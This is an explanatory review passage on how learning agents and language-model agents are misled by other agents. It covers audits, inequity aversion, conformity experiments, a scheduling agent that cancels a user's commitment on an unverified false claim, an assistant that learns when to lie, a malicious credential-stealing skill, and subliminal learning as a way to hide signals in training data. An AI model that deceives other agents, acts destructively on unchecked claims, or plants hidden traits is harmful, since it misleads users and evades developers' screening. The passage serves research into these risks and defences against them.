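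That advice applies when a learner has plenty of feedback and caution only slows it down. It is less convincing when the agents need to cooperate, because caution held back the loss-limiting agents in the Stag Hunt.

### Where trustworthy audits would come from

A learner in Harvest already has one source of outside evidence in its environment reward, which it receives directly and can record separately from the incentives other agents send. If neighbours reward it for staying away from a patch, it can visit the patch now and then and count the apples. It forgoes an incentive on each visit, and the count depends partly on what the other agents have just done.

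A few visits also can't show what the learner would have achieved with more practice. Comparing the learner with a copy trained without incentives would show this, but that comparison is much harder to make for a robot already at work than for a simulated agent.

Fixed rules take less work to use, but someone has to write them. Ghasemi and Crowley consider this the main limitation of ESA and suggest discovering rules automatically. But if a learner learned its rules from the evaluators' scores, dishonest evaluators could influence the rules too.

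Random audits also work poorly against a source that is honest until the stakes are high. Suppose 1 round in 100 is high-stakes and the learner audits 5% of rounds at random. On average, the learner will first audit a high-stakes round after 2,000 rounds, about 20 of them high-stakes. If the learner can tell which rounds are high-stakes, it could catch the first lie by auditing all of them, which is only 1% of rounds. To prevent the loss as well, it would have to audit before acting.

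Audits also cost money. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, modelled this for users of AI systems and the companies that develop them. They define trust as checking less often. In one of their strategies, a user checks every time until the system has been safe for a set number of rounds, then checks only occasionally.

In this model, successful checking can give users a reason to stop checking. If every developer is safe, a user who checks gets the same benefit as one who doesn't, minus the cost of checking. Once users stop, a developer gains by making an unsafe system unless the penalty for it is greater than the cost of making the system safe. Bashir and colleagues found that safe systems became widely used when penalties were at least this high and users could still afford to check occasionally. In the other long-run outcomes, developers made unsafe systems that were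 either widely used or not used at all.

### Detecting and punishing deceivers

A learner might also try to identify deceivers before they do any harm. Chelărescu considers two ways to do this. One is to probe an agent repeatedly, classify it by its behaviour, and assume that an agent that has cheated once will always cheat. He objects that this would be "highly unethical", because it means tempting the agent to deceive just to see whether it will.

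He doesn't explain who would be wronged. The objection is strong if the agent represents a person or if the test puts others at risk, but weaker for a program tested in a simulation. Probing has practical problems too. If the agent is still learning and its deception succeeds in the test, the test rewards it for deceiving. An agent that can recognise a test can behave well until the test ends. A learner that never reconsiders its verdict will go on rejecting an agent that has since learned to be honest.

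His alternative is to classify agents from cheap talk, meaning messages that don't lower the sender's reward or commit it to anything. He thinks this would be less intrusive and harder to notice. But because sending these messages has no penalty, a deceiver can learn to send honest-sounding ones too. In the hidden-role game described earlier, agents that earned a bonus for disguising their role learned to do so through their actions, which are harder to fake than words.

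Other protections don't require the learner to find out who is lying. Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, called inequity aversion. In its simplest form, agent i judges an outcome by

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − β × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward. Each term compares it with every other agent's reward and counts a gap in the opposite direction as zero. Hughes and colleagues compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. In their games, agents applied the formula to running totals of recent rewards, and every agent could see everyone else's total.

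Strong enough guilt could discourage an agent from deceiving others. In the earlier invented example, the deceiver ended up with 10 apples and its victim with 1, when each could have had 6. If β is the strength of the deceiver's guilt, it values that outcome at 10 − 9β and the equal one at 6, so it would prefer honesty only if β were greater than 4/9.

Five guilty agents did well in Cleanup, where two of them regularly cleaned the river for the group. But Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", because nearly everyone in the group has to feel guilt for it to work. An agent without guilt can leave the cleaning to the others and keep its apples. Designers can give guilt only to their own agents, and a deceptive agent is likely to have been built by someone else.

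Fewer agents need to be envious for the group to benefit. In Harvest, one envious agent among five could keep the group from stripping the orchard by fining those that took too much, but the fines wiped out a large part of what the group gained from the extra apples. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, where fines can discourage agents from taking apples but don't encourage them to clean.

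Chelărescu suggests that agents could protect themselves by punishing those that gain an unfair advantage. He adds that they would need to know whether the advantage came from deception, and they can't learn this from envy. In another of Hughes and colleagues' games, two agents sat in separate rooms, and one started with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer could press a button to remove all the apples that the other hadn't yet collected. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples and the other agent had done nothing except start with more.

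## Language-model agents that accept what other agents tell or teach them

The agents in Harvest and the Escape Room started with random moves and learned almost everything from reward. A language-model agent has learned from a huge amount of human writing before it meets another agent. Ferrarotti and colleagues stress that this gives it knowledge and expectations about social behaviour that a game-playing learner lacks at the start. Other agents influence it mainly through text, so a false message may lose its effect when the conversation ends. The effect lasts longer if the agent saves the message in a memory file, and longer still if someone trains a model on it.

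Most of these agents collect no reward as they work, so researchers can't measure lost return. Instead, they usually compare the accuracy of an agent's answers before and after it hears from others. A drop in accuracy is the closest equivalent to the loss Chelărescu described for a deceived agent. Some experiments measure the effect on a whole group, which was his other concern. Others find harm to the agent's user, who doesn't appear in his argument.

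### Giving up a correct answer

The simplest test is to let a model answer alone and then tell it that everyone else disagrees. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, did this with 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They told each model that four other models had all given a different answer, but the researchers had scripted those answers. The questions came from MMLU (general academic knowledge), GPQA (difficult science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options).

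| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers dropped for the peers' wrong one | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Wrong answers dropped for the peers' correct one | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

An agent with unconditional trust would score 100% in both rows. The models came fairly close to that on SimpleQA. On MMLU they were much more selective, giving up wrong answers more than twice as readily as correct ones. The first row measures the deceived agent's own loss of accuracy.

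Individual models differed widely from the average. On MMLU, the share of correct answers that a model abandoned ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. Model size did not predict this share, but models that scored higher when answering alone conformed less. The relationship was even stronger across MMLU's 57 subjects, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity.

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Four peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

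The number of peers mattered more than how they expressed themselves. On MMLU, one wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct answers, about half as many as four did. The four peers overturned fewer when they said they were certain (18.6%) and slightly more when they gave a one-line reason (24.9%). But agreeing peers may have copied one another, in which case their agreement would be little better evidence than a single opinion.

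In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in varied similarly across four models, from 8% with Qwen3.5-4B to 90% with a Llama model. The paper also measures how strongly the internal activity of agents that gave in still reflected their original premise. In Qwen3.6-27B, this trace was 45% as strong as in agents whose peers had agreed with them, and in the Llama model, 6%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of agents answered different questions, but it suggests that an agent can change its answer without losing all trace of what it had worked out.

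### Labels and past agreement

A model's response to its peers also depends on which group it is told they belong to. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers, who were unanimous and equally wrong in every condition, and varied only arbitrary group labels. With no labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. The figure rose to 16.4% when a model was told that it and its peers all belonged to "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when the peers belonged to "Group Green" instead.

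A deceiver could exploit this by claiming to belong to the right group, if nobody checks the claim. Labelling the peers as safety-aligned didn't remove the effect. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of it and halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%.

Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter among otherwise wrong peers reduced conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made no difference. When the majority came from the model's group and the dissenter came from the other group, the model became more likely to follow the majority, with conformity reaching 21.4%. Hussain and Nielbo's peers had no group labels, which may explain why the results differ. In a system that mixes several companies' models, a correct warning from one company's model could therefore make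 another company's model more likely to follow a wrong majority from its own company.

Agents can also judge their peers by past behaviour. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a test called KAIROS that simulates a quiz contest. The model sees its own and its peers' answers from earlier rounds, then hears from the peers on a new question before answering it. Peers that had never agreed with Qwen2.5-14B before got it to abandon 32.5% of its correct answers for wrong ones, while peers that had always agreed with it got it to abandon 46%.

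So the model did take its peers' record into account, but that record showed how often they had agreed with the model, not how often they had been right. A deceiver could build such a record by agreeing on questions that don't matter, much like the sellers who were honest in small sales and cheated in large ones. Like the other conformity tests, this one measures the loss in the agent's own accuracy.

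### Resisting bad advice and still taking good advice

Designers can reduce conformity by telling a model to stand firm, but then it may ignore corrections too. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such instructions, scoring each on how often the model kept a correct answer and how often it accepted a correction. One instruction told the model to be confident in its own judgement, and another, called Reflection, asked it to reconsider its answer.

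All five raised the first score and lowered the second, except where they had almost no effect. On MMLU, Reflection helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. It would therefore help overall only if models that were right faced a wrong group almost twice as often as models that were wrong faced a right group. That seems unlikely in a team of mostly competent, honest agents.

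Instructions fail in this way because a wrong group and a right one can send the same kind of message. The model needs information from another source to tell them apart, as Ghasemi and Crowley's learner did when its evaluators disagreed. Hussain and Nielbo found that step-by-step reasoning can provide it, but only for some questions. In MMLU subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer, models that reasoned kept 7.2 percentage points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more of the corrections. In subjects that depend on remembering facts, reasoning had no clear effect on either.

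Training gives better results than instructions, at least on the kind of questions used in training. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn they generated several possible replies and followed the conversation onwards from each one. A reply's score was

s(reply) = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies that follow it

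A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore earn a high score if it led to correct answers later. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair, using conversations that called for holding firm, conversations that called for giving way, or an equal mixture. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction | Average |
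|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep correct answers, because in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training improved the model's scores on both accepting corrections and keeping correct answers. In a separate test of persistent persuasion, it also lowered the rate at which the model adopted false claims from 60.8% to 22.7%.

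Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also measured the effect on a group by having the 70B model discuss trivia questions with a weaker 8B model. Without the training, the pair did about as well as the stronger model when the weaker one answered first, but lost most of the stronger model's advantage when the stronger one answered first. With balanced training, the order mattered much less, and the pair's average accuracy rose from about 72% to 74%.

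The trained model mostly decided whether to change its answer by comparing the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the other agent's. Those two probabilities alone predicted its decision correctly in about 96% of cases. The other agent's apparent confidence made no significant difference. This rule is sensible for trivia that the model has partly learned, but it doesn't protect against a lie to which the model assigns a higher probability than the truth.

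Song and colleagues also trained models by showing them the correct answers. The models then accepted corrections 6.6 points more often but kept their own correct answers 16.3 points less often. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer worked better. Training made the models better at the quiz, but even the best version answered fewer questions correctly after hearing from peers (60.7%) than alone (65.6%).

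### Deceivers that try again

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies pressure that builds up over a journey, whereas most conformity tests apply it once. In a simplified model of New York, 150 "blue" agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 "red" agents tried to persuade them to take routes past billboards. All ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, and the blue agents couldn't see which agents were red. The researchers then retrained both sides over ten rounds, which Blumenkamp and Prorok had left to future work.

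Blue agents followed less than 10% of the malicious suggestions at the next step, but 84.6% of the agents that rejected a suggestion at first were manipulated later. Repeated exposure explains some of this, since an agent with an independent 10% chance of following each suggestion has a 65% chance of following at least one out of ten. Agents ended up at a billboard in 56.6% of cases after one meeting with a red agent and in 94.8% of cases after several.

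These figures probably overstate how much harm the later conversations caused. The main measure counts any visit to a billboard, including one the agent might have made anyway. Agents that got lost also had more time to meet red agents, so getting lost may have caused some of the repeated meetings.

CONSCIENTIA also has separate scores for rejecting bad advice and for following good advice from other blue agents. In later rounds, the blue agents followed more good advice while still rejecting most of the bad. The share of agents that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% before training to 57.3% in the tenth round. Even in the safest round, the eighth, 70.7% of blue agents passed a billboard.

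This experiment is the closest of these to Chelărescu's scenario because it measures how much worse the deceived agents do at their own task. When red agents were most persistent, 31.4% of blue agents reached their destinations, compared with 63.0% when red agents were least persistent. The researchers combined arrivals, billboard visits and journey length into a single score, and the blue agents' average stayed below zero throughout.

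A deceiver can also choose when to lie. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how much they trusted each one's answer, and the team scored the points that went to correct answers. The assistant was right 75% of the time for ten rounds. For the other fifteen, it used a model of how the students' trust changed to decide when to lie.

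The more sophisticated of the two assistants that Musaffar and colleagues tested significantly lowered the teams' scores. The students learned to trust it less, but too late to prevent the loss. The researchers then gave the same games to four language models and asked them to divide the points. The models saw the chat, the answers and everyone's record, but not the questions, because they might have remembered those from their training data. All four also lost points, so the loss measured here is the team's.

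The before-and-after comparison measures more than misplaced trust. A lying assistant gives the team fewer correct answers, so the team would score lower even if it kept dividing its points in the same way. Comparing the lying assistant with one that made the same number of errors at random would separate the two effects.

### Acting on claims that nobody has checked

Everyone in a trivia game learns the right answer at the end of the round, but an agent arranging meetings may never find out that another agent misled it. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that scheduled meetings between a professor and students. In one experiment, an agent falsely told another that an event in its user's calendar had been cancelled.

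When both agents ran on GPT-5.4, the deception worked in every run. The deceived agent removed or overrode the existing commitment to make room for the new meeting. In some runs it noted that nobody had verified the cancellation but went ahead anyway. When one of the two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the deception worked in 20% or 30% of runs, depending on whether the professor's or the student's agent was the target. In one of the failed attempts, the professor's agent asked for proof and offered another time.

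The GPT-5.4 agent trusts this one kind of claim almost unconditionally. But the agent's user misses the original appointment, and the agent loses nothing that the experiment measured.

The models refused when users told them outright to lie, but they passed on the false cancellation when a user presented it as fact. An agent can therefore spread a lie without any hidden aim, and a recipient that could detect dishonest agents would find nothing suspicious about this one.

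A different experiment measured harm to the group. One agent answered promptly but kept making excuses for why its user couldn't attend a group meeting. In every set-up, the agents then booked the meeting in at most 60% of runs. But a failed meeting is weak evidence of deception, because honest agents often failed too. With seven participants and a separate memory for each conversation, honest agents agreed on a time in 20% of runs when all of them used GPT-5.4, and in none when the professor's agent used Claude. Giving each agent one memory for all its conversations raised the success rate in the Claude case from 0% to 90%.

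Chugh and colleagues propose several layers of protection. Agents would have verifiable identities, and a filter would check whether a sender has the authority to make a particular claim, so that a student's agent couldn't cancel a professor's other appointments. Signed records would let others investigate afterwards. These protections would let an agent refuse claims based on what the sender is entitled to say instead of how trustworthy it seems. The researchers have not yet tested them.

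### Whether newer models do better

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill in the blank in a sentence. They then had it choose between two words, first alone and then after up to ten supposed participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

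All six models followed the others, but only when the group's word was close to what they already wrote. With ten participants, the share of times a model chose the group's word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes written that word itself, and by 30 points if it had never written the word but the word meant much the same as its favourite. The share did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. For words the models had sometimes written, the rise was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5 (33 points) and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash (73 points).

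This experiment wasn't designed to detect a loss to anyone, and it found none. Most of the sentences have several good endings, so an agent gives up nothing by going along with the group on whether a soup is "surprisingly delicious" or "surprisingly flavourful". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that others could lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps, but they tested only single steps.

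The newest models in this test don't trust unconditionally, since even ten participants almost never persuaded them to switch to a word with a very different meaning. It is harder to tell whether they do better than older models, because the studies mostly compare different companies' models, not successive versions of one model, and use different tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was much harder to deceive than GPT-5.4 in the scheduling experiment, but Chugh and colleagues had refined their attacks on GPT-5.4, so the comparison favours Claude.

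More capable models seem to have an advantage when they can check an answer for themselves. In Musaffar and colleagues' trivia game, the models never saw the questions, so they couldn't check the answers. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most points under attack, though they had more to lose because they started with the highest scores. Better reasoning may help little when every piece of information comes from other agents.

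### Skills and memories that agents share

Many agents now keep notes and "skills", which are written procedures they can reuse, so a false message they save can still mislead them in later conversations. An agent that installs a skill from another agent follows the author's instructions every time it uses that skill. In the collusion experiment described earlier, a memory of past rounds was enough to keep agents colluding after the reward for collusion had ended.

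Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, spent a month observing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and several similar sites. Moltbook had about 168,000 registered agents at the time. They exchanged workflows, security advice and designs for memory files, and commented on one another's work. One agent discovered that a skill presented as a weather tool was stealing login credentials. Within 24 hours, other agents had built tools for checking skills.

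This is encouraging evidence that agents can warn one another, although the tools arrived only after the malicious skill was circulating. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much harm the skill caused. Stolen credentials would mainly hurt the agents' users, and a shared skill could expose many users at once. The observations are also limited evidence about agents, because people configured the agents and may have written some of the posts.

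Memory files create a further problem that the agents themselves discussed. One widely read post pointed out that an agent remembers what it wrote down, which may differ from what happened. If an agent saves a false claim without recording who made it, the claim may later look like something the agent established itself, and the agent could not check the sender's reputation. Users can open the file and delete the note, which is much easier than finding and removing a habit in a game-playing agent's neural network.

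### Training on what other models write

Developers often train one model on text that another has produced. The model being trained cannot reject an example. Each example adjusts its parameters, much as each incentive adjusted the policy of an LIO recipient, so this kind of training is the closest that language models come to unconditional trust. Only the developers can reject examples, by screening the text beforehand.

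Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even after the output has been screened, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's, although no animal appeared in its training data.

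Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original parameters W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank r sets its size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead. They also did not see it in Llama 3.1. But they tested only open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works.

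The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using an opening line that said the student was ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers when given the same line, but in about 1% when given the model's usual opening line.

This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but also makes the trait easy to miss. A developer who tested that student only with the usual opening line would have concluded it had learned nothing unusual. A preference for wolves is harmless, and the experiments measured no loss to the student, its users or a group.

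This would matter more if the trait were harmful. Nief and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use the effect to hide signals in training data, and a screen that checks only the text's meaning could let such data through. To catch such influence, developers would have to examine the model's behavior after training, under more than one set of instructions.
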